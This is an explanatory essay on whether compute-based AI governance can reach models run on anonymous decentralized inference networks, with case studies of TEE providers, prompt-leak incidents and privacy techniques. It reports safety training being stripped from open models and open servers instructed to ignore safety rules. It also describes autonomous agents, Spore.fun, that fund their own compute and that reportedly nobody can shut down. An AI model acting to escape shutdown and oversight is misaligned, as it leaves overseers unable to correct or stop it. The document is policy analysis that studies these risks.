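# Can AI Be Governed Through Computing Power Once Models Run on Anonymous Decentralized Networks?

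## Why governments regulate AI through computing power, and the case that it will stop working

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", that AI systems need. Governments do this when they restrict exports of advanced chips, or when they attach legal duties to models that took an enormous amount of calculation to build. The approach is based on the fact that the most capable models are built in large data centers, which few firms own. Some networks now run AI models on computers with many unrelated owners, and some of their builders also want to hide customers' identities. Whether governments can use compute to regulate a model on such a network depends first on the difference between building a model and running it.

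### Building a model and running it

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model, cut into fragments called tokens, and a program adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Inference is the use of the finished model. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the process in which an AI "generates outputs based on a given input". Inference happens both when a chatbot answers a question and when an AI agent works through a software task overnight. It requires only the weights and enough hardware. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

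Regulators count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training, uses the standard estimate for language models:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

Training usually takes between 5 and 8 operations per weight for each token of training data. At 6 operations, a model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A common rule of thumb for running a model is two operations per weight for each token it produces, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes this model about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. The training run takes as much computation as about thirty billion such answers.

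Inference nonetheless takes up most of the computation that goes into AI, because models are used so often. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which much later work builds on, cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 percent of its workload. But running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, by the paper's estimate, while training it takes thousands or tens of thousands. The distinction between training and inference is also less firm than it looks, since a developer can often get better answers from the same weights by spending more computation on each one.

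### Why governments chose computing power

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and chips, and a government could in principle regulate any of these. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict once published because anyone can copy them for free. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make them easier to govern.

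Large clusters of AI chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a large power connection. By one estimate, only about 140 data centers of the largest class existed in 2023. Chips in such numbers "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously", according to an essay in Lawfare. But an inspector who finds the building can learn little about the models inside unless the owner cooperates.

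Chips are also excludable: a person can use one only by owning it or renting it from an owner, who can cut off access. Renting gives governments more precise control. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that nobody can take back a chip after export or control what its new owner does with it, whereas a cloud company can shut off a customer at any moment.

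Computing power is quantifiable because an official can count chips, look up how many operations each performs per second, and multiply by the hours of use. Cloud companies already meter chip-hours to bill customers. Nobody can measure a research team's talent this way.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced AI chips. Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing the graphics processors used in data centers. A government that wants to change where the chips go therefore has to deal with only a few companies. Advanced AI chips were also fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule can cover them without affecting phones and laptops.

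These properties apply to chips in large quantities. Sastry and colleagues rated a trained model on the same scale as low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability. They compare training to uranium enrichment, in which a scarce input passes through an expensive process that inspectors can watch. But they note that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of model weights, which lets a moderately skilled person avoid the cost of training.

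This is a large part of why they wanted governments to regulate the development of models and not only their use. A single copy runs on little hardware, so finding every copy is close to hopeless, and fines will not deter a thief or a hostile state. Some dangers also don't depend on how much a model is used, because a pathogen design spreads just as well if the model that produced it ran only once. They conclude that compute controls may affect when a capability spreads and to whom, rather than whether it spreads. So they already concede, in the best-known case for compute governance, that small uses of released models will escape it.

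*Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) goes further, arguing that what people call AI is a worldwide ecosystem of devices, networks, data and software, and that "AI" does not usefully name a thing to govern. If sound, this objection applies equally to rules on training and rules on inference. Critics who point to anonymous networks make a narrower case and accept that compute governance once made sense.

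### Whom the rules bind, and when

Three instruments matter for that case. A compute threshold binds a model's developer once the computation spent on training passes a set figure. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, an idea from banking, requires a company that rents out computing power to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. Misuse monitoring is done by whoever runs the model as a service. The operator works request by request, checking prompts, outputs and patterns of use for signs of harm, and can suspend an account.

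The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The model with 100 billion weights from the example above stays below that threshold when trained on 10 trillion tokens and crosses it when trained on 20 trillion. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent way to check them.

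These plans rely heavily on cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares them to airlines, which must check who is boarding, and to banks, which must keep records and refuse suspicious business. A cloud company could protect a model from theft, record who used how much computing power, verify that customers are doing what they claim, and cut off those who break the rules. It could do much of this without reading customers' data. Billing information and basic technical measurements are probably enough to tell a large training run from large-scale inference and to estimate its size. To check more detailed claims, such as what data went into a model, the company would need access to the customer's code and data.

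The customer in such a scheme is typically an AI firm that rents a large cluster. People who use the firm's chatbot are customers of that firm, and the schemes mostly don't regulate them. Egan and Heim excluded computation for inference from their proposal. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what governments could do at the inference stage, found no duty attached to inference in any of the three threshold regimes it examined. Preventing harmful answers is therefore largely left to the companies that host models, which tie requests to accounts, keep logs for a time, filter outputs and suspend offenders. These measures depend on the host being willing to take them.

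### The argument for failure

A person with open weights and a good enough computer can run a model without a hosting company. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how the downloads that let poorer countries use AI without the hardware to train it also let anyone strip out a model's safeguards and run it unsupervised. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model by Meta, with $200 and one graphics processor. Meanwhile, the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

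Hardware still set a limit, because the largest open-weight models do not fit on a household computer. Someone who needed a rack of chips had to rent it, which again involved a cloud company that billed its customers. A decentralized inference network could remove that limit. It runs models on machines with many independent owners, and software matches the machines with users instead of a single company doing so. If the network also conceals who its users are and what they ask, they can use the computing power of a data center with the privacy of a home computer.

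Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, draw the general conclusion. Every major framework for governing AI, they argue, presupposes a developer, deployer or operator whom the law can identify and compel. They break this down into four conditions. There must be someone to address, officials must be able to observe whether that party complies, some authority must have jurisdiction over it, and its compliance must actually change what the system does. In their view decentralized AI can defeat all four. Applied to inference and to compute rules in particular, the argument has five premises:

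1. Compute rules work only through a party that regulators can name, that can see what is running and that can refuse service.
2. Anonymous decentralized inference leaves no such party.
3. These networks can obtain and run models capable enough to do serious harm.
4. The rules in force have no other hold on that use.
5. Governments cannot close or steer the networks by acting on those who build, supply and use them.

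Therefore compute-based governance fails for this use.

The opening premise generalizes from the role that Heim and colleagues gave to cloud companies, and it depends mostly on the word "only". It also groups together three abilities that can exist separately: identifying a customer, seeing what the customer is running, and shutting it down. A company may know a customer's name without knowing what the customer is running. The owner of a machine in a network may be able to switch it off without being able to read the prompts.

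The claim that no such party remains has to hold for everyone involved in such a network, including the people who own the machines, those who write the software that matches machines to users, and those who run websites that take requests and pass them on. If any one of them can be identified, can see the work and can stop it, the claim is false for that network.

To run a dangerous model, a network needs the model's weights, which somebody must have released or stolen. It also needs machines with enough memory, and connections fast enough to make the answers useful. If a network could run only weak models, it would matter little that it escaped the rules.

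The last two premises block two replies, though they may look unnecessary because, if compute rules work only through a certain party and that party is missing, the rules have already failed. One reply is that the law applies earlier, for instance to the developer who decides whether to publish the weights, so that a rule covers the model's use even though nobody monitors it. The fourth premise is that the rules now in force do not do this, which leaves open what a new law could do.

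The other reply is that a government can go after the network itself, through the people who write its software, supply its machines or handle its payments. Hu and Rong distinguish an accountability gap, where officials can find nobody to hold responsible, from an incapacitation gap, where they find the person but this makes no difference to the system. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a program that pools cryptocurrency payments so that outsiders cannot match senders to receivers. It kept running after a court sentenced one of its developers to more than five years in prison in 2024. The fifth premise is a prediction that inference networks will withstand enforcement in the same way. It is the most openly empirical of the five, because governments have spent decades acting against encryption, anonymous browsing and untraceable payments, and the results are on record.

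### Four things the rules might do

Compute governance has several purposes, and it could fail at some but not others. It can show officials who is running which models, at what scale and for what. It can prevent a harmful use, or at least delay it and make it more expensive. If harm does occur, it can identify the culprit afterward, which Heim and colleagues list among the main reasons for keeping records. It can also slow the development of new frontier models, the most capable of their day, or make that development conditional on safety measures.

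The last of these jobs depends on training, so a network that only runs finished models does not directly affect it, but decentralized training would. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that methods which need little communication between machines could make training runs harder to detect and shut down. Some engineers present this as an attraction. After citing reasons compute is governable, *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) continues: "A decentralized training protocol attacks this bottleneck directly." Decentralized training is a separate threat with its own technical obstacles, and a government could permanently lose its ability to monitor inference but keep control of frontier training for years.

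The regime can fail to detect or prevent misuse and still identify the culprit. Suppose a man rents a few chips from an ordinary cloud company, loads an open-weight model without safeguards and has it write malware. The company sees only a small inference job and a paid invoice, so it neither learns what he is doing nor stops him. Months later the police trace the malware to the rented machine and get his name from the billing records. If he had used a network as anonymous as the argument supposes, the regime would have failed to identify him too, but the threshold would still bind the developers of the next frontier model.

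## What makes an inference network decentralized or anonymous

According to the second premise, an anonymous decentralized network has nobody regulators can identify who can both see what is running and refuse service. Whether this is true depends on the network, because "decentralized" and "anonymous" each cover several properties that don't have to occur together. A network can use thousands of strangers' computers while one company decides which of them get work. It can hide prompts from the machines' owners while whoever runs the website that takes the requests knows who every customer is.

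### Who controls a network

An inference network needs machines, a way of matching jobs to them, software, and a model to run. Different people can control each of these.

Darkbloom, a test-stage network that runs models on idle Apple computers, decentralizes only the ownership of the machines. According to Eigen Labs' *Cost-efficient private AI inference*, Mac owners supply the machines and keep all the revenue from requests during the test period. A central coordinator picks a Mac for each request. The owners install a self-updating program from Darkbloom, and the two models on the price list come from Google and OpenAI. The network also depends on Apple's certificates to verify the hardware in each Mac.

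Cocoon, a network linked to the messaging service Telegram, has "workers" that run models and "proxies" that pass requests to them. According to COCOON, anyone with a suitable server can run a worker, but the project's team operates the proxies. The team also manages a registry of the proxies' addresses and the software and models that the network accepts. The registry is stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so anyone can check it. COCOON plans to let outsiders run proxies and to let its community govern the registry by vote. Until then, the team could presumably remove a model from the registry without reading anyone's prompts. Cocoon also depends on Nvidia hardware, since COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing* lists Nvidia's chips and signing keys among the things users must trust.

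In June 2026, the decentralized AI newsletter Own Your Mind scored 14 computing networks out of 20 for how open and widely spread their infrastructure is (*Distributed hardware, centralised control*, 2026). The scores ranged from 6 to 16. Flux scored highest, with about 7,000 machines in 67 countries and no permission needed to join. Render has about 15,670 registered operators but scored lowest, because the network decides who may join. The marketplace io.net uses processors in more than 138 countries, but a single organization runs the closed-source software that decides what runs where. Hu and Rong place io.net near the decentralized end of their scale, as a market open to anyone in which a protocol does the matching, but that description fits its machines better than its management. The scores are one writer's judgment, and the newsletter holds tokens in several of the networks, including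 Render and the marketplace Akash.

Some networks leave decisions to the holders of a cryptocurrency token, so the number of holders matters. Researchers have measured this for Bittensor, a collection of markets called subnets, each for a task such as running models or generating images. It had 128 subnets as of March 2026, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). In each subnet, "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. The network pays 41 percent of newly created tokens to each group and 18 percent to the subnet's owner. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the tokens that it and its backers have locked up, so stake is a form of voting power.

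Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined daily records for 121,567 wallets in the 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets could control a majority by colluding. Payments were less concentrated, with the top 1 percent receiving a median of 24 percent. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI project, and their data stop just before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards between subnets. Concentration figures also depend on how they are calculated. When *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared two other tokens, one looked about six times as concentrated as the other on a standard index, but the gap was due to how many tokens each protocol held itself.

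A high concentration of stake weakens the claim that nobody is in charge, but it helps a government less than it might seem, because officials who want to pressure the biggest holders must first find out who they are. A wallet doesn't identify its owner, and Bittensor's founding document promises miners who can "exist globally and anonymously". Nobody seems to have published a comparable outside count of the operators behind Cocoon, Phala or Darkbloom, so the projects' own documents are the best evidence of who controls what in those networks.

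### Five ways to run a model

Running a model on one's own computer is the most private option, because no one else is involved once the user has downloaded the weights. But *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) found that consumer apps for running models locally can store prompts in plain text, where anyone who seizes or breaks into the computer could read them.

A person can also use a server that somebody else has left open. Ollama, a popular free program for running models, by default accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on. If the owner changes one setting, strangers anywhere can send it prompts, often without an account or password. The owner pays for the electricity and may not know this is happening.

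GPU marketplaces such as Akash and io.net rent out other people's graphics processors. Customers load a model onto the rented machine, much as they would with an ordinary cloud company. How much the marketplace learns about customers depends partly on how they pay. In June 2026 io.net began accepting payments through Stripe, a conventional payment company that keeps records, and through x402, a system that lets AI agents pay for computing time with no human involved.

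The owner of an ordinary rented machine can inspect what runs on it. Dragos, a security company, demonstrated a similar risk in a marketplace for ready-made inference, where each request goes to the reseller with the lowest price. Over several months it sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each contained a fake password-like key, and any attempt to use it revealed that someone had read the prompt. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that a seller could switch on logging and keep customers' prompts, and that the sellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. Spreading inference over strangers' machines can therefore make it less private than using a large company. A regulator may still gain nothing from this, since the person able to read the prompts may be an unknown individual with no duty to report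 what they find.

Other networks split one model across several machines, as the open-source system Petals does. A language model processes text through a fixed series of layers. One computer runs the first few layers and sends the resulting numbers to the next computer, which runs the next few, and the chain repeats for every token. Each machine also stores its results for earlier tokens, so it has to stay in the chain or pass those results on.

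*An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It proposes a general design for such networks. Each participant generates a cryptographic key to serve as its identity and locks up money as a deposit. A machine that returns false results loses some of its deposit. The network can therefore punish cheating without learning the owner's name, but the penalty does not help police identify the owner. Wang and colleagues do not assume that the data passing between machines is confidential.

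The last type relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), sealed parts of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Cocoon and Phala use them, and Darkbloom aims for the same result with Apple's security hardware and a locked-down program. Unlike the other networks, these three promise that the person running the model cannot see the prompt.

That promise covers the machine owner but not necessarily anyone else. In Cocoon, the "client" that sends requests is normally an app's server, such as Telegram's, and COCOON states that the client can see prompts and responses. A Telegram user's words may therefore be hidden from the stranger whose processor handles them but not from Telegram, which also knows the account. Requests to Phala enter through the company's own gateway, which runs inside a TEE, according to Phala's *Private Inference*.

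The table shows who can learn what in each type if the user takes no extra steps, such as disguising their internet address. The entries follow from the designs, not from measurements of how the networks behave in practice.

| Type | User's identity | Prompt | Payer | Node operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own computer | No outside party | Anyone with access to the computer | Nobody pays for the answers | The user is the operator |
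| Server left open | The server's owner sees an internet address | The server's owner | The owner bears the cost; users pay nothing | The owner's internet or hosting company |
| GPU marketplace (Akash, io.net) | The marketplace sees an account or wallet | The machine's owner, unless the machine is sealed | The payment company, or anyone who can link a wallet to a person | The marketplace sees an account or wallet |
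| Split model (Petals) | The machines that the user contacts see an internet address | Possibly the machines in the chain, which handle unprotected data | Varies; where there are payments, the network sees a key or wallet | Other participants see a key and an internet address |
| TEE network (Cocoon, Phala, Darkbloom) | The app or gateway where the user has an account | The user's app, if it runs on a server; not the machine's owner, if the seal holds | The app or gateway | Whoever runs the coordinator or proxy |

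Node operators in TEE networks may become easier to identify over time. Someone with physical access to a sealed machine has more ways to attack it, so customers have reason to care where it is. Phala has been working with Intel and other networks on Proof-of-Cloud, a scheme to verify the physical origin of machines. Adopting such checks makes customers' privacy more credible but reduces operators' anonymity.

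### What a scan of open servers found

The largest count of AI servers outside the big platforms comes from *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security firm, and Censys, which scans the internet. Over 293 days, the study recorded 175,108 different publicly reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

Most of these hosts were rarely online. More than a third appeared in the scans only once. About 23,000, or 13 percent, appeared more than a hundred times and accounted for nearly 76 percent of all observations. A smaller group of 5,000 was online 87 percent of the time on average and had greater capabilities. Nearly half of all hosts advertised that their models could use tools, meaning they could run code or operate other software. At least 201 hosts gave their models standard instructions to ignore safety rules, and there may be more because the scan could read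 only the instructions that servers revealed.

SentinelLABS concludes that no central action could turn off this collection of servers. That is true of the collection as a whole, but cloud companies host much of it. A cloud company has a contract with its customer and can disable a server, as SentinelLABS points out, whereas a home internet connection offers fewer ways to intervene. By one classification of the hosts, 32 percent were with the largest cloud companies and another 32 percent were on telephone or home internet networks. Servers at small cloud companies tended to stay online longer.

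The study also describes nearly one-fifth of the infrastructure as "anonymous", which overstates what it measured. The scanners could not identify the type of network for 16 percent of hosts under one method and 19 percent under another. The internet providers for these hosts may still know who their customers are, and nothing suggests that the owners were trying to hide.

The models varied much less than the machines. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 families held the top three places in the same order whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or days online. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion" because responsibility for running models is scattered over thousands of homes and server rooms, while everyone depends on a few labs for the models. Labs therefore have some control over what such servers run later, because they decide whether to publish each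 model's weights, but they lose that control over a model once they publish it.

The scan provides little evidence about networks designed to be anonymous. It found machines that accept connections from anyone, mostly because someone changed a setting. Cocoon's workers make outgoing connections to its proxies, so they don't need to accept connections from strangers. The scan could also miss servers that require a key or run software other than Ollama. It doesn't show who sends prompts to a server, how many they send or whether anyone pays. The number of hidden inference servers could be far below or well above 175,108 without changing the scan's result.

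### Whether anyone can stop the system

Hu and Rong divide decentralized AI into six layers: the weights, the training, the computers, the "harness" of instructions and tools that turns a model into an agent, the agent's identity, and its ownership. Each layer can be more or less centralized, and people can mix them, so Hu and Rong would object to judging networks one type at a time. Someone might run a downloaded model on a stranger's sealed machine with freely copied agent software, and let it pay its bills from a cryptocurrency wallet that only the agent controls. In their view, control can fail even if no layer is fully decentralized, because partial losses of control compound.

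A decentralized or anonymous network can create an accountability gap, where nobody can be held responsible, or an incapacitation gap, where a known person cannot change the system. One can occur without the other. For example, an agent with no known owner may run on a machine that its host could unplug. According to Hu and Rong, either gap is enough to defeat any rule that works by telling someone what to do.

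If every request has to pass through one coordinator, whoever controls that coordinator can stop the service, even if every other layer is decentralized. Hu and Rong answer that agents can move to other infrastructure when governments apply pressure. The disagreement is then about how easily agents can move and how much they lose by moving.

Hu and Rong's leading example is Spore.fun, a group of AI agents that issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing and produce successor agents. The agents run in sealed machines on Phala. Hu and Rong write that even the people who launched the agents cannot inspect them, seize their funds or shut them down.

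People other than the launchers are also involved. On May 31, 2026, an attacker began using a bug in Phala's cloud service to alter sealed machines that belonged to other customers. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that a customer noticed something odd the next day, that all the affected machines had stopped about an hour later, with the changes undone, and that the company also banned accounts. So Phala could halt customers' machines even though it is not supposed to be able to see inside them. Phala has also said that a restricted set of "gatekeepers" guards its network's master key. This doesn't prove that the company could end Spore.fun, whose agents might have copies elsewhere. But Hu and Rong's argument requires that nobody can stop Spore.fun, which is a stronger claim than that its creators cannot.

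Phala was also part of a harder test in November 2026, which involved OpenRouter, a gateway that passes each customer's request to a company hosting the chosen model. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) notes that OpenRouter advertises more than 600 models from more than 80 providers. After Dragos reported that some providers had leaked prompts or ignored privacy settings, OpenRouter removed three of them, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It had not named the three by December 1.

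Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that Phala was apparently one of the three, and the traffic figures are consistent with this. OpenRouter had been sending Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, but sent none after November 11. The public announcement followed on November 22.

The loss was small relative to OpenRouter's total traffic. OpenRouter handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, so Phala's share had been between 0.16 and 0.3 percent. All the TEE providers together carried at most 0.5 percent. These figures leave out customers who go to a TEE provider directly, and they don't measure demand for private inference in general, but they suggest that TEE inference was still a niche product among the customers of a large gateway.

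Neither gap was fully present here. Phala is a named company that publishes incident reports. OpenRouter could contact its customers, since it notified those who might have been affected, and it could probably have read many of their prompts. Dragos found that every company that passes a request along can see the whole prompt and response, so a sealed machine at the end of the route offers no protection from the gateway unless the customer encrypts the prompt first. Together, the two companies could identify at least some customers, see at least some prompts and refuse service, the three abilities that are missing according to the second premise.

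OpenRouter's decision did not shut down Phala, which still had its own gateway. The models Phala served were also easy to find elsewhere. Of the 20 on OpenRouter's *Phala* page, 16 came from four Chinese labs (DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Z.ai and Moonshot AI), and other providers can host the ones with published weights. A customer who only wanted an answer from one of these models could easily switch providers, though one who wanted a sealed machine had fewer options. It is unknown where Phala's lost traffic went, so it is hard to say whether the disconnection prevented any use or merely moved it.

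OpenRouter also had a commercial reason to act, because its customers wanted their data kept private. If a government asked it to drop a provider for being too private, it would have to act against the interests of some of those customers. The request would also work only if the government had power over the gateway and the network depended on it. Phala was unusually easy to cut off because it got most of its traffic from one company. A network whose users connect to it directly would lose much less if a gateway dropped it.

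## How a network hides who is asking and what is asked

A request to an AI model can reveal what the user asked, the internet address it came from, who paid for it and whose machine did the computing. A tool that hides one of these facts usually leaves the others exposed. Venice, for example, is a gateway marketed for its privacy. According to NEAR AI, a company that runs models for Venice, the processor handling a request in Venice's ordinary mode can read that conversation but cannot see the user's identity or earlier conversations.

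Someone who wants to hide more has to combine tools. *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Unveils “Paranoid Mode” Privacy Stack For AI Agents* (Faridi, 2026) describes an experimental setup that Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, outlined in October 2026 for his own AI agents. The setup uses an anonymous payment system to hide who pays, the Tor network to hide the internet address, and software on his own device that rewrites prompts before they leave it. Whether the second premise is true depends on how well such tools work and whether people use them together.

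### One request through sealed hardware

Many companies that run models promise "zero data retention", meaning that they do not store prompts after answering them. Customers can't easily check this, and the test prompts that Dragos planted suggest that some companies break the promise. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that one Chinese AI lab opened web links hidden in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as not to be collected or retained. In November OpenRouter withdrew its zero-retention label from 125 of its providers' model listings, some as a precaution.

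A trusted execution environment is meant to replace the promise with something the user's software can verify. Drawing on Miller's description, a request goes through these steps:

1. The processor signs a certificate, called an attestation, stating which code is running in its sealed part. The user's software checks the signature and compares the code's digital fingerprint with the one published for the provider's source code. If they differ, it should send nothing.
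2. The software encrypts the prompt with a key that only the sealed code can undo.
3. The encrypted prompt goes to the machine, often through a gateway that passes it on without being able to read it.
4. Inside the seal, a small program decrypts the prompt and hands it to the model, which computes the answer on a graphics processor with a protected mode of its own.
5. The sealed code encrypts the answer so that only the user can read it, and sends it back.

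This costs little speed. Phala puts the slowdown below about 7 percent for typical queries, though that is the company's own figure.

The encryption hides the words of each message but little else. Whoever runs the gateway can still identify the customer and see the size and timing of each message. The machine's owner can see when encrypted traffic arrives and how much. In Darkbloom, each response also carries a signature from the Mac that produced it, and Eigen Labs publishes the certificate chain. The signature doesn't name the Mac's owner, but it could help an investigator link jobs done on the same machine.

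These protections also depend on signing keys that a few chip makers hold: Intel for Phala, Apple for Darkbloom and Nvidia for Cocoon. If one of these keys leaked, an ordinary machine could pass as a sealed one. This dependence may also give the chip makers, and the governments they answer to, some control over the networks.

Centralized companies can use this technology too. Meta built a sealed system to summarize WhatsApp messages without Meta being able to read them, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, as Miller notes. A regulator can easily find either company, and both have customers with accounts. Sealed hardware therefore weakens misuse monitoring even where nobody is anonymous.

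### Failures of the hardware and of the software around it

An attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is free of mistakes, that the provider switched the protection on, or that the machine is in a guarded building. Each of these gaps has played a role in recorded failures.

According to Miller, the breached server at Phala was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. The hardware didn't fail, because the server wasn't using it properly. The attacker also had to break into a monitoring system outside the TEE. Dragos's planted prompts uncovered this and other breaches across three providers. The Hacker News reports that attackers there copied prompts for months without anyone noticing, almost certainly including real customers' requests.

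*Is private inference real yet?*, a comparison of providers from May 2026, had already found that every model under Phala's own name started from development software that gave the operator a means of access. The attestation recorded this setting, so an expert could find it, but few customers would know what to look for. In the incident at Phala's cloud service that June, the fault was again in control software. The attacker may have read settings that customers had stored in encrypted form, according to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026).

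Between November 6 and 8, an attacker got inside NEAR AI's sealed environment by exploiting a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and a mistake in NEAR AI's own software. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder could have watched requests on one server on November 8, including confidential ones. The hardware worked as designed, but it protects the sealed code from the machine's owner, not from bugs in that code.

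The data confirmed stolen from NEAR AI mostly identified users. The intruder downloaded account details of about 100 users, including names and email addresses, from an older system, and took data from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE. NEAR AI had strong protection for prompts but stored these account details on less protected machines.

Venice's encryption had a design flaw. The key that determines who can read an answer traveled outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's own server handled it. An insider, or anyone who broke into that server, could have substituted another key and read the answers. Miller describes this as a possibility and reports no case of it. The flaw matters to regulators because it gave Venice a technical way to read answers that its customers believed it could not read. A gateway that fixes the flaw also loses this way of reading answers.

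People reviewing the code had come close to finding both faults. The company teemoon noted in August that some of NEAR AI's control functions needed no password, but missed how an outsider could reach them. Four volunteer reviews of Venice since March, including one by Miller, missed the problem with the key. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that Phala, NEAR AI and Venice share.

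Professional audits have found similar mistakes elsewhere. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that would have broken WhatsApp's privacy promise, all of which Meta fixed. Cure53 (2026) found that ExpressVPN's AI service did not verify the signatures on attestations, which defeats much of their purpose. These faults can be repaired, so the 2026 findings are weak evidence about how private sealed inference will be in a few years.

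Physical attacks are harder to repair because the hardware itself fails. Two groups of researchers demonstrated such attacks in 2025. Battering RAM exposed protected memory on servers with an older type of memory chip. TEE.fail worked on the newer type and extracted the keys that machines use to sign attestations, so a false attestation could look genuine. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a third attack, from September 2026, in which researchers read the private memory of a sealed machine and made a machine under their own control pass as a trusted one.

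All of these were laboratory demonstrations, and they require physical access to the server. In a large company's data center, few people have that access and most are employees the company can identify, whereas in a network open to anyone, the machine's owner is a stranger who always has it. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, argues that the industry has repurposed this hardware for threats it was never designed to meet, and notes that Intel designed its original version for copy protection on desktop computers.

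Proof-of-Cloud and similar schemes check where a machine is. Ordinary attestations don't establish this, even in large data centers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google's cloud offered no real endorsement that a given sealed machine belonged to Google.

### Computing without trusting the chip

Homomorphic encryption is one of two cryptographic methods that could hide a prompt without sealed hardware. The user encrypts the prompt, and the machine calculates on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the user has the key to. Neither the chip maker nor the machine's owner could reveal the prompt, even under a court order.

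Multiparty computation splits the data between several machines instead. To hide the number 7, for example, the user could send 19 to one machine and −12 to another. Neither number alone reveals the 7. If both machines triple their numbers, they return 57 and −36, which add up to 21, or 3 × 7. The data stays secret only as long as the machines' owners don't combine what they received, so a government that could compel enough of them to do so could read the prompt.

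Tripling a number is easy under either method, but a language model also performs steps that are not simple additions and multiplications. The machines in a multiparty computation must exchange extra messages for these steps in every layer and for every token. Homomorphic encryption has to approximate them with long chains of arithmetic and periodically clean up errors that build up in the encrypted numbers.

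*Hidden No More* (Thomas et al., 2025) describes cryptographic methods in general as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. *PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) used three-party computation to run a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion weights, and took about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take about three and a half days. *THOR* (Moon et al., 2024) used homomorphic encryption on BERT, a much smaller model that processes text but doesn't generate it, and took ten minutes to process 128 tokens on one graphics processor.

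Cryptographers keep improving these methods, so the older figures overstate how slow they are now. But PUMA would have had to run 3,000 times faster to write ten tokens per second, a modest speed for a chatbot. For now, a network has to use sealed hardware to hide prompts from machine owners while running large models at normal speed.

In a split-model network such as Petals, most machines never receive the user's text, only the long lists of numbers that earlier layers produce. This gives limited privacy, because a participant in the chain can recover much of the text from those numbers. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu et al., 2025) reports an attack that recovered 88.4 percent of the tokens in a test using airline reviews and a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, compared with 22.8 percent for the best earlier method.

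Thomas and colleagues recovered prompts almost perfectly from the intermediate values of several models. Their method also worked against three schemes that shuffle the values before sharing them, though the schemes' designers had argued that nobody could undo the shuffling. Splitting a model across machines therefore does not hide the prompts. Any skilled operator in the chain could probably read the prompts passing through, and so could a police force that added its own machine to the network.

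### Paying without an account

None of these methods hides the payer. Companies usually bill by account, and the account is linked to a bank card or a cryptocurrency wallet. *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, describes two unsatisfactory options for companies selling inference. They can ask customers to identify themselves, which links every request to a person, or they can take a separate blockchain payment for each request, which is slow, expensive and traceable.

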